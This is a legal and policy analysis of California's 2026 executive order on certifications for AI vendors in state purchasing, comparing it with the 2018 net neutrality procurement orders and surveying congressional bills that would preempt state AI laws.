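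California has a reasonable answer. When the legislature authorized the fleet rules, it clearly meant to reduce pollution, but the Ninth Circuit still upheld them for government purchases. Two years after *Brown*, the court wrote that preemption does not depend on officials' "subjective reasons" for a contract term. A preamble signed by the governor is stronger evidence than a private motive, but judges still have to look at what the term does. The order also recites the state's responsibility to ensure that AI tools protect privacy and civil liberties, which is easier to present as a customer's concern.

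The sentence about shaping the market would therefore probably do little harm to a narrow certification, but more to a company-wide one, which would in fact shape the market. DGS could improve the record by publishing each question with an explanation of why a department needs the answer.

A vendor might also make the weaker argument that California buys so much technology that its terms bind the whole industry. The manufacturers tried this in the fleet case but offered no evidence of the government's market share and could not cite a case in which a state had lost the doctrine's protection because of its market power. The judges in *Cardinal Towing* left open what should happen if a government's business were so large that losing it shut a company out of the rest of the market. A company that sells AI to banks, hospitals and retailers around the world would have difficulty proving that losing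 California's business had that effect.

A vendor might also argue that California is not spending its own money when federal funds help pay for a benefits system. In *Johnson*, the challengers cited a New York case in which an appeals court held that a state has no interest as a buyer in saving another government's money. The Ninth Circuit replied that a state still has an interest in having the work done well, whoever pays. California could therefore insist on an accurate benefits chatbot even if the federal government paid half the cost, unless the grant's terms provided otherwise.

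### Free speech limits on a government buyer

A certification that survives a preemption challenge can still violate the First Amendment. Employers' free speech was at stake in *Brown*, and the Cato Institute's brief, *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown*, relied heavily on the First Amendment. But the Court decided only whether the NLRA preempted California's law. The First Amendment, like the guarantee of equal protection, binds a state buyer whatever Congress does about preemption.

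In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county board ended the contract of a trash hauler who had publicly criticized the board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speech on public issues. A government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its needs as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. The justices did not decide whether the same protection covers a company bidding for its first contract.

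California therefore could not safely cancel Tamarack's contract over its chief executive's testimony against a state AI bill. The two courts in Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon disagreed about whether the government had retaliated in this way. California would need to be able to show that it acted for reasons related to the contract.

Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down that condition as it applied to American groups. The Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to make a group profess the government's beliefs as its own. The case involved grants rather than purchases, though a court could easily apply the same reasoning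 to a contract.

Under that reasoning, California has wide freedom over the product it buys. It can require the benefits chatbot to avoid political commentary or to describe state programs in the state's own words. It can probably also ask for facts, such as whether Tamarack tests for unequal error rates and who reviews the results. But it should not require Tamarack to declare that it shares California's view of fairness in AI. Such a requirement is a real danger because Section 1 refers to "harmful bias" and "free speech", and people disagree about both along political lines.

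Suppose Tamarack also runs a chatbot for a conservative magazine that argues against affirmative action. If a court treated the chatbot's answers as speech by Tamarack or the magazine, California could not punish Tamarack for them by refusing to renew the benefits contract. Limiting the certification to the product offered to the state would protect California against this free-speech claim as well as against preemption.

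### Whether Congress could override purchasing terms

Congress can remove the presumption that protects state buyers. In *Boston Harbor*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied it only "in the absence of any express or implied indication by Congress" to the contrary. Fletcher likewise wrote that Congress was "of course free to amend" the Clean Air Act if government purchases undermined it.

Whether a federal AI statute preempted California's contract terms would depend heavily on its wording. In *Cardinal Towing*, the Fifth Circuit thought the phrase "force and effect of law" seemed to invite a distinction between regulating and buying. If Congress used that phrase and said nothing about procurement, California could argue that its contract terms were not preempted. The argument might succeed because Fletcher applied the market participant presumption to an express preemption clause, even though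 the Ninth Circuit no longer applies the separate, general presumption against preemption to such clauses. California would have much less room to argue this if Congress overrode any state requirement on AI models "including a condition of eligibility for a public contract".

The state would then have to argue that Congress lacked the power to do this. Claiming that its purchases are not interstate commerce would help little, since it buys AI from companies that operate nationwide. It would have a better argument under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

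Under Supreme Court decisions based on the Tenth Amendment, Congress may regulate people and companies directly but may not give orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the justices struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. They explained that a valid preemption law must regulate private parties. California would argue that a federal ban on state purchasing conditions regulates only the state. Under such a ban, a bank could still demand a bias certification from an AI vendor, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could not.

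Congress might respond by giving AI companies a federal right to compete for public contracts without such conditions. In *Murphy*, the Court accepted that the federal airline deregulation law gives airlines a similar kind of right, to be free of state rules on fares and routes. Tamarack's claim would be considerably more intrusive, because it would assert a right to the state's business on terms the state had rejected, while an airline wants only to be left alone.

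Federal lawyers would also cite *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), in which the Court allowed Congress to apply federal wage law to a city's transit system. They could add *Reno v. Condon* (2000), in which it upheld limits on the sale of drivers' personal information by state motor vehicle departments. Both cases show that Congress can sometimes regulate states when they act in a market. However, the wage law also covered private employers, and the privacy law also restricted private companies that resold the data. An override aimed only at government purchasing would not regulate private companies in the same way.

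The Ninth Circuit thought it "possible" that parts of the market participant doctrine have "a constitutional dimension" that protects states from Congress, but it did not need to decide the question. It cited for comparison a case that *Garcia* had overruled. California would therefore have a serious argument against a federal law that singled out state purchasing, but it could not count on winning.

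Even a valid override would have practical limits. Congress might stop California from asking about Tamarack's other customers, but it would find it much harder to make the state buy a chatbot it did not trust. A department could cancel the project, hire more people to answer the phones or write the software itself.

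## The net neutrality purchasing orders of 2018

Eight years before Newsom's order, six governors used state contracts to preserve net neutrality after federal officials had repealed it and tried to stop states from restoring it. The episode is the closest earlier parallel to California's order, and it led to a lawsuit over whether a state could avoid preemption by acting as a customer.

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it or deliberately slowing it down. Most versions also forbid paid prioritization, in which a website pays the provider to deliver its traffic ahead of other traffic.

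### The federal repeal

In 2015 the FCC banned blocking, throttling (deliberate slowing) and paid prioritization, and adopted a general conduct standard against unreasonably interfering with what people could reach online. In December 2017 it voted to repeal all four rules and rely mainly on requiring providers to disclose their practices. The repeal also reclassified broadband from a telecommunications service, which the FCC can regulate much like telephone service, to an information service, over which it has far less power.

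The FCC also tried to preempt "any state or local measures that would effectively impose rules or requirements" it had repealed, along with any stricter ones. USTelecom's *Stipulation Regarding Temporary Stay of Litigation and Injunction* (2019) reproduces the passage. The FCC wanted uniform federal rules instead of a "patchwork" of state ones, as Trump later did for AI. Its preemption clause had no exception for state purchasing.

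### What the governors demanded

Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, signed the first order on 22 January 2018, and Andrew Cuomo of New York followed two days later, according to Orrick (2018). Phil Murphy of New Jersey and Phil Scott of Vermont, a Republican, signed theirs in February. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, also counted orders in Hawaii and Rhode Island. Murphy acknowledged that New Jersey could not "unilaterally regulate net neutrality back into law" but said it could use its "power as a consumer", according to MediaPost's *NJ Governor Imposes Net Neutrality Rules*.

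The State of Montana's *Executive Order Providing for Internet Neutrality Principles in State Procurement* (2018) covered much more than the state's own internet service. To win a state contract after 1 July 2018, a provider "must not, with respect to any consumer in the State of Montana", engage in any of the four practices the FCC had once banned. A company that provided internet service to a state office in Helena therefore had to follow the same rules for its household customers in Billings.

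| State | Signed in 2018 | Contracts covered | Customers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 22 January | Awarded after 1 July 2018 | All consumers in Montana |
| New York | 24 January | New or renewed from 1 March 2018 | The state, and perhaps all customers |
| New Jersey | 5 February | Awarded or renewed from 1 July 2018 | All consumers in New Jersey |
| Vermont | 15 February | All state agency contracts with internet providers | "Customers", with no geographic limit |

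New York's *Executive Order No. 175* is the hardest to interpret. Cuomo told agencies to contract only with providers that "adhere to net neutrality principles", which suggests a company-wide commitment. But he also told them to put protections into the "internet services provided to Affected State Entities", which a provider could do just by never blocking or slowing a state office's traffic.

The governors explained their orders as purchasing decisions more carefully than Newsom did. Bullock called Montana's order "an essential response for state procurement policy and local economic needs", closely following language the Supreme Court had used to describe legitimate purchasing. He also pointed out that many state services existed only online. That gave Montana a reason, as a customer, to care about household connections, because a state website is of little use to residents whose provider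 slows it down. But this does not explain why the promise also had to cover films and games.

Vermont's legislature then turned the promise into a certification. Act 169, which Scott signed on 22 May 2018, required a provider to demonstrate to the secretary of administration that it did not engage in the banned practices anywhere in Vermont. Lawmakers added a finding that a government acting as a market participant has "unrestricted power to contract with whomever it deems appropriate". The finding overstated the law, since the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from Wisconsin in *Gould*.

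New York's rule still depends on a governor's order. Legislators have introduced a bill to put it into statute in every session since 2017–2018. The latest version, *Assembly Bill A7126* (New York State Senate, 2025), was still listed in committee.

### The lawsuit against Vermont

Five trade associations for internet providers sued Scott and three other Vermont officials on 18 October 2018, in *American Cable Association v. Scott*. They argued in their *Complaint* (2018) that the FCC had expressly preempted both the order and Act 169, because Vermont was reinstating rules the FCC had repealed. They also argued that federal law forbids treating an information service as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on equal terms.

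The associations' remaining claim relied on the dormant Commerce Clause. They argued that internet traffic constantly crosses state lines, so a provider cannot apply Vermont's rules to data passing through Vermont and New York's rules when the same data passes through New York.

The associations expected Vermont to argue that it was a market participant. They accepted that a state may generally choose the features of a service it buys for its own use. But they argued that Vermont was trying to control service to every customer, and that the Supreme Court had rejected this kind of indirect regulation in *Gould* and *Brown*. They also argued that if Vermont won, other states could use their spending to undermine federal law on almost any subject, including civil rights.

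Vermont officials had given the associations useful evidence. The Public Service Department had warned lawmakers that a court would probably reject any law that "directly or indirectly seeks to legislate or regulate net neutrality". When Scott signed Act 169, he wrote that it might need changes "to mitigate the risk of expensive litigation".

The associations had the stronger argument about the scope of the promise. A state contract that controls a household's private subscription resembles San Francisco's preempted rule on domestic partners. Vermont could have defended a promise limited to state offices' connections much more easily.

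Vermont first tried to have the case dismissed without a ruling on that question. According to MediaPost's *Vermont Asks Judge To Throw Out Challenge To Net Neutrality Law*, the state's attorney general argued that the associations lacked standing to sue because they had not identified any provider that had changed its behavior because of the contract terms. In USTelecom's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and to Stay* (2019), the associations replied that their members held or might seek state contracts and had never agreed to follow the general conduct standard.

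On 14 March 2019, four weeks before a scheduled hearing, the two sides agreed to pause the case while other courts reviewed the FCC's repeal. Vermont promised not to enforce its order or Act 169 in the meantime. It agreed to halt enforcement again in September 2020, and in May 2021 the two sides extended the pause to wait for a Ninth Circuit ruling, according to Law360's *American Cable Association et al v. Scott et al*.

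Communications Litigation Today's *FCC and 2nd Circuit Decisions Shift Landscape for Vt. Net Neutrality Case* (2024) reported that an April 2022 court order extended the pause in the lawsuit again but allowed Vermont to start enforcing its law. The suit could resume after a Second Circuit decision in April 2024, but it does not appear to have produced a ruling on the market participant defense. The certification requirement was still in Vermont's statutes after the legislature's 2026 session (Vermont General Assembly, *Internet service providers; net neutrality compliance*).

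### How states regained the power to regulate

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the net neutrality repeal but removed the main obstacle to state rules by striking down the FCC's blanket preemption of them. The FCC had given up most of its power to regulate broadband by classifying it as an information service, so it could not forbid states from regulating it. The court left open whether a particular state law might still conflict with federal policy.

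California regulated directly, through a 2018 net neutrality statute that binds internet providers whether or not they sell anything to the state. The Justice Department and the trade associations sued, though the Biden administration later withdrew the federal suit. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the law, reasoning much as the D.C. Circuit had. The associations dropped their case that May after three straight losses, according to Stanford Law School's *ISPs Drop Legal Fight Against California Net Neutrality Law*. They kept the right to refile it.

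The Free State Foundation (2022), which opposed state broadband rules, argued that the question remained open, citing a federal trial judge's decision that the FCC's repeal preempted a New York law on broadband prices. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in April 2024 (van Schewick, *2nd Circuit*, 2024). The FCC had voted a day earlier to restore federal net neutrality rules, but the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, 2025).

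These rulings concerned the FCC's power to override state law, so they left largely untested whether a term in a state contract amounts to regulation. Once states could regulate internet providers openly, judges had little reason to decide that question. California did not need to defend its statute as a purchasing decision, and it could not have done so.

California could therefore cite *Mozilla* if the FCC or another federal agency tried to preempt state AI laws without clear authority from Congress. The case would not help if Congress overrode those laws by a valid statute.

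### Whether providers changed their conduct

Almost all providers had already pledged not to block or throttle traffic, but they had left themselves free to offer paid prioritization, according to Next TV's *New York Governor Mandates Net Neutrality in Contracts*. The orders therefore added a ban on paid prioritization and, in several states, the vaguer conduct standard. They also let the state, as a customer, enforce the existing pledges.

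The day after Scott signed Vermont's order, Tim Wilkerson of the New England cable association said its members already followed net neutrality principles. But he wanted "a clear and predictable national standard" instead of differing state rules (Associated Press, 2018).

There is little evidence that the purchasing terms changed how providers treated their customers. In their complaint, the associations did not name a provider that had changed a product or lost a contract, although an example would have helped their case. They relied instead on the FCC's finding that the federal conduct standard had led providers to delay or abandon new services. That finding is evidence that a vague rule can discourage new services, but it concerns an industry-wide rule, not a contract term.

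The available evidence suggests that providers still wanted the states' business. The associations told the court that some members had been negotiating with Vermont agencies since Scott signed his order and that members intended to keep bidding. In Montana, state and local governments had about $50 million in contracts with companies including Verizon, AT&T and Charter, according to the Benton Institute's *Montana governor's order requires net neutrality for companies seeking state contracts*. Neither fact shows that providers would have accepted terms that forced them to give up a profitable practice.

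Vermont is also a poor test of how providers respond, because the state agreed not to enforce its rules for much of the period between 2019 and 2022. A provider could have ignored them then without risking its contracts.

### How California's order compares

The 2018 orders generally covered fewer subjects than N-5-26 but imposed firmer duties. They required providers to stop specific practices, while Newsom asked for recommendations on how vendors might explain their policies on bias, illegal content and civil rights. Most of the 2018 orders clearly covered customers other than the state, but DGS and CDT could still choose a narrower scope for N-5-26.

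An AI company can probably limit a promise to what the state buys more easily than a broadband provider can. The associations said providers could not apply different rules to traffic in each state, but Tamarack could give California's benefits chatbot its own instructions and tests without changing the version it sells to banks.

The dispute over the conduct standard shows the risk of vague wording. The associations insisted that providers could not know what the standard prohibited, while the bans on blocking and throttling described practices that most providers had already renounced. A certification on "human autonomy" would invite the same complaint, but asking Tamarack whether residents can reach a human employee would not.

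The governors in 2018 faced a federal preemption order aimed directly at what they were doing. Several copied the repealed rules almost word for word, which made it easy to argue that they were trying to undo a federal decision. Newsom faced no comparable preemption when he signed N-5-26. The National Framework was only a recommendation and included an exemption for state purchasing, and the order's certifications did not revive a repealed federal AI rule.

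California therefore started from a stronger legal position than Vermont, but it could end up in a weaker one if Congress expressly overrode state purchasing terms for AI.

Vermont's legislature found that many residents could not easily choose between internet providers. A state office in a remote town might have had the same difficulty, and if its only provider refused the net neutrality terms, the office could have lost its connection. Vermont's *Executive Order No. 2-18* (2018) allowed waivers for a "legitimate and significant interest of the State", which could have covered such a case.

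A California department buying a benefits chatbot could reject Tamarack and consider bids from several other companies, so it can require a certification with less risk of going without the service. But a department that already depends on one company's software may have no practical substitute, and DGS could adopt a similar waiver for that situation.

The 2018 orders also had a wider potential effect because a handful of broadband companies could serve most of a state's households, so each company-wide promise covered many people. California would need certifications from many more AI vendors to have the same effect, unless it focused on the fewer developers whose models those vendors use. An internet provider also has cables and customers in the state that it cannot easily abandon, while an AI company can decline California's contracts and keep selling to everyone else.

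## Bills in Congress that would override state AI laws

Vermont had to defend its net neutrality terms against a federal order that made no exception for state contracts. California's certifications would face a similar threat only if Congress overrode state AI rules, which it had not done by early December 2026. Lawmakers had written several proposals to do so, but these differ widely in how they would treat a state that sets terms for the AI it buys.

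Suppose California's certification puts three questions to Tamarack, the company bidding to supply the benefits chatbot:

- **Spanish question:** How often does the chatbot give wrong answers in Spanish?
- **Training-data question:** How did the developer of the underlying model check its training data for bias?
- **Camera question:** How does Tamarack stop the security firms that buy its camera software from using it unlawfully?

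### The moratorium of 2025

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 was the broadest of these proposals. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing rules that limited, restricted or regulated AI, including software that automates decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It exempted laws that facilitated AI. A rule that sped up state purchases might have qualified, but California would have had difficulty defending a certification under that exemption because it adds a step before a sale.

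The moratorium's verbs also left room for dispute over whether it covered a state's own use of AI. If California requires a department to test its benefits software before using it, the state is regulating an AI system in the ordinary sense of the word, even though it is instructing only its own employees. On that reading, the moratorium would have suspended parts of California's contracting manual. California would have replied that "regulate" does not cover a buyer's choices, citing the presumption the Supreme Court applied in *Boston Harbor*. That argument would probably have protected the Spanish question, but it would have been much weaker for the camera question, which has little to do with what California is buying.

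Senator Cruz argued that state regulation would hold back the market's growth. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected to the moratorium, calling it "reckless" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Supporters shortened the moratorium from ten years to five, but the Senate still voted 99–1 to remove it from Trump's budget bill.

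House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again to override state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump backed the attempt, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China would otherwise catch up. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill", and Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defense.

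*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". The main proposals of 2026 instead combined an override of state laws with new federal duties for AI developers.

### Blackburn's draft and the Great American AI Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum groups it with the broader proposals for a national AI framework. A framework that broad could displace California's certifications, depending on whether it includes the purchasing exemption that the White House recommended the same month.

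Blackburn's draft included strict safeguards for children. The House draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June had none, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, and a spokesperson for Obernolte said he wanted Congress to handle child protection separately. Many state AI laws protect children, and without federal safeguards in return, supporters of those laws had no reason to accept an override.

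Obernolte and Trahan called their draft the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including "determining training or fine-tuning objectives", training the model, and testing whether it is ready for release.

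The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists exceptions for generally applicable laws, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI, but none for state purchasing. California would therefore have to defend its certification under the general wording.

The Spanish question would be safe because it concerns how a finished chatbot performs for residents, which is a matter of use. The camera question would probably be safe too, because it asks what customers do with software that Tamarack has already released. Questions closer to the state's purchase are usually easier to defend, but here the camera question, which is furthest from it, would be easier to defend than one about the model California is buying.

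The training-data question would be at risk because choosing and checking training data is part of development. California's existing contract terms, which call for vendors to measure bias in their training data, would be at risk for the same reason.

California could not rely on careful drafting to avoid the override, because courts often look at what a state law does rather than what it claims to regulate. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Federal law did not let states regulate how slaughterhouses operate, and California could not get around that by regulating the sale of their meat.

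A vendor would argue that a purchasing condition works the same way, since Tamarack can answer well only if someone trains the model differently. But the meat law applied to every sale in California, while Tamarack would lose only one contract by refusing to answer and could still sell the same chatbot to any bank in the state. California could also argue that a question in a bidding document is not a "law or regulation". These are good arguments, but the state would have to persuade a court to accept them. An express exemption would make most of them unnecessary.

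The draft could also have affected section 5 of Newsom's order, on watermarks. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the draft would override part of SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, which departments must follow when they watermark their own AI-generated images. California could presumably keep watermarking its own images, because generating them is a use of AI, but it could no longer require developers to build in watermarks. Trahan's office also expected the draft to override AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, and California's law on frontier models (the most advanced AI models).

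### The argument over the June draft

The sponsors argued that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan, who had favored more oversight of AI, said she came to support the bill because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

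The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for AI rules into a ceiling, preventing states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said this did not justify overriding the states.

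Bullock took a position between these groups. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules and license auditors better than any state agency could. Illinois, for example, requires audits of frontier developers but lets the developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient.

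But Bullock judged the draft harmful as written because it would override far more state law than it would replace with federal rules. Along with the frontier safety laws, it would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and the law that replaced Colorado's original algorithmic bias law. It would also stop states from passing stronger laws for three years. Bullock proposed that Congress displace state rules on catastrophic risk only where it had written federal rules to replace them.

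That criticism is persuasive. AI was changing so quickly that even a period limited to three years could include most of the decisions states wanted to influence. The narrower exchange would also remove most of the danger to California's certifications, because bias, illegal content and civil rights are not mainly questions of catastrophic risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing "any law, regulation, order, or other requirement that imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

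- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks
- reports of safety incidents

This wording is broader than the June draft's because a court could easily call a certification an "order" or "other requirement", so California could no longer argue that the override applies only to laws and regulations. The override also has no expiry date, but it covers far fewer subjects. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that gives a Fresno resident the wrong answer about food assistance falls far below that threshold.

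All three of Tamarack's questions therefore appear to fall outside the subject areas, so California would not need an exemption to ask them. The bill still includes an exemption, which would let states keep their authority over requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments".

The word "or" helps California because it separates procurement from use, as Trump's December 2025 order did but the National Framework did not. Under this wording, the camera question would probably still qualify if Congress later added surveillance to the subject areas.

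The bill would also give Section 3 of Newsom's order some protection. If California excluded vendors of every kind after certain court findings, it could rely on the bill's separate exception for general laws that do not target AI developers. If it excluded only AI vendors, it could rely on the purchasing exemption.

The exemption covers purchases "by State governments", but the override also binds cities and counties. Counties administer food assistance in California, so a county might want to copy the state's certification for its own chatbot. A vendor could argue that a county is not a state government and is therefore not exempt. California would answer that counties are legally parts of the state. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "and their political subdivisions".

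### What California could do with the exemption

The exemption matters most for subjects that the certifications do not yet cover. California's frontier safety law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would replace many such state rules with federal ones, although the word "new" in the override makes it unclear whether it would replace duties that developers already have under state law. Newsom's order lets DGS and CDT add subjects to the certifications. If the state law were overridden, the two agencies could require similar information, or an outside audit, as a condition of selling AI to the state.

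On its face, the exemption would let California require this information from developers that want state contracts. The FRONTIER Act would make state purchasing more important, because California could no longer require the same information from every developer.

A developer could still sue. The exemption limits only how courts read section 9. In a 2000 case about car airbags, the Supreme Court held that a savings clause does not by itself prevent ordinary conflict preemption. A judge might therefore find that a California contract term obstructed federal policy if it demanded a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and federal rules required the developer to keep them secure. A request for a summary of safety tests would be much less vulnerable to that challenge. The First Amendment would also still apply.

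The bill defines a developer as any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless it is "solely a deployer". If Tamarack uses another company's model without changing it, the override does not protect Tamarack. If it trains the model further on thousands of benefits cases, it may become a developer. A state rule could then be valid against one chatbot company and invalid against its competitor because of a technical choice that residents would not notice. The purchasing exemption avoids this problem for state contracts, since it does not depend on who the vendor is.

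The sponsors presented the bill as a uniform standard aimed at the largest companies. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that advice from researchers and civil society had produced a better bill than the June draft. The changes support that claim. The July bill expressly exempts laws protecting children from AI, which the June draft did not, and its override is close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock had recommended.

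The override protects AI developers of every size, but the federal duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to the largest companies. If a smaller developer found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing, it might owe no federal duties, and states could not impose their own on the covered subjects. The Commerce Department could not easily close that gap, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

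The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day the sponsors introduced it, and to the Science Committee for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill of their own by September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Stan wrote that the draft would also override state AI laws, citing a Reuters report based mainly on Senate aides and people close to the talks. The negotiators had not published any text.

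The override's effect on California would depend on whether it covered only the subjects of the federal duties. An override of state rules on catastrophic risk would barely affect the certifications. An override of all state AI laws, in return for federal rules on a handful of companies, would be closer to the 2025 moratorium. Cruz led the moratorium effort, so the broader version is a real possibility. Klobuchar instead said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

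On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic was an unusual source for a bill to override state AI laws, because it had long presented itself as the developer most in favor of strict regulation and was still fighting the Pentagon over limits on its own model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned proposals the company had already published into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Cimino wrote, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,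 that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz objected that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company would accept.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. For California, the important part of any new version would be its override of state laws. Anthropic would benefit from a clear purchasing exemption, because it sells to California while a federal designation still keeps it out of much military work. But as an AI company, it would also benefit from having to answer fewer questions from customers, so it may not support a broad exemption.

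### How the proposals compare

The table covers the proposals whose approach to state law is clear enough to compare.

| Proposal | Date | What it would preempt | Exemption for state purchasing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill | 2025 | Laws limiting, restricting or regulating AI, for ten years and later five | None, apart from an allowance for laws that facilitate AI | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
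| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Not among the exceptions in the sponsors' summary | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act took up its frontier AI provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Yes, for "procurement or use" by state governments | In House committees |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Depends on the final text | In negotiation |
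| Anthropic's draft | October 2026 | Some state AI laws | Depends on the promised revision | Never introduced |

### After the midterms

The Democrats' victory in November changed who will write the next override. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Until then, Republicans could still try to attach an override to a must-pass bill, as Scalise did in 2025. But they would need Democratic votes in the Senate for most bills, and Democrats have little reason to agree before January, when they could negotiate better terms.

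From January, Democratic leaders can keep a moratorium like the one from 2025 off the floor of both chambers. They cannot easily enact their own version, because Trump can veto it and they would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority for an override. Preemption is therefore most likely to pass as a trade like the one in the FRONTIER Act, in which Trump gets a national standard on some subjects and Democrats get federal duties for developers.

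Democrats disagree about whether to make such a trade. Trahan, Peters and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Klobuchar was negotiating in the Senate, while the House Democrats' AI commission had rejected the June draft. Subramanyam called the July bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed something it could pass.

Democrats who dislike the trade could propose a federal minimum that lets states go further. This would answer Carson's objection about a ceiling, and California could keep its certifications without a purchasing exemption. But it would give developers little relief from differing state rules. That relief is the main thing the White House and much of the industry want from a federal law, so Trump would have a strong reason to veto the bill.

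The administration has its own reason to want legislation on the most powerful models. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from public use by invoking export controls, which Congress had not designed for AI. Bullock argues that without a statute, officials will keep improvising, with little process for the companies affected. A law to solve that problem would deal mainly with catastrophic risk and could leave bias and surveillance in state contracts unaddressed.

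The purchasing exemption should be one of the easier parts of any bill to agree on, since the White House recommended one and a bipartisan group of House members put one into legislative text. Its wording could still change late in the negotiations. If lawmakers replaced "procurement or use" with the Framework's "own use", Tamarack would have a much stronger argument for refusing to answer the camera question whenever the override covered that question's subject. Either version would protect the Spanish question.

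## What California did after signing the order

Congress had not overridden California's AI rules by early December 2026, so the state was free to finish the work Newsom assigned in March. State agencies had to complete almost all of it by 28 July. A month before that deadline, Newsom announced a statewide agreement to buy Claude from Anthropic, and in September he returned to regulating the AI industry directly.

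### What the agencies produced by the deadline

More than four months after the deadline, DGS and CDT do not appear to have published any recommendations for certifications. They may still have met the deadline, because the published order required them to send their recommendations to the governor but did not require them or Newsom to make the recommendations public. GovOps likewise did not have to publish its advice on excluding vendors over court findings. A company like Tamarack therefore cannot tell whether Newsom is still considering the certification recommendations, has rejected them or never received them.

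Newsom's later statements suggest that little had come of the work. Executive Order N-9-26, which the California Governor's Office published in September, lists the results of his 2023 order on generative AI, including purchasing guidelines, reports and pilot projects, but describes only the aims of N-5-26. *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release from two weeks after the deadline, promotes the Claude agreement, faster hiring and simpler tax filing but does not mention certifications. Newsom's office calls many of its AI policies the first of their kind, so it would probably have announced a finished certification.

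Neither document mentions the watermarking guidance or the data minimization toolkit, but the agencies may have finished them. CDT could have sent the guidance straight to departments. The toolkit should be easier to find, because Newsom told agencies to "publish" it.

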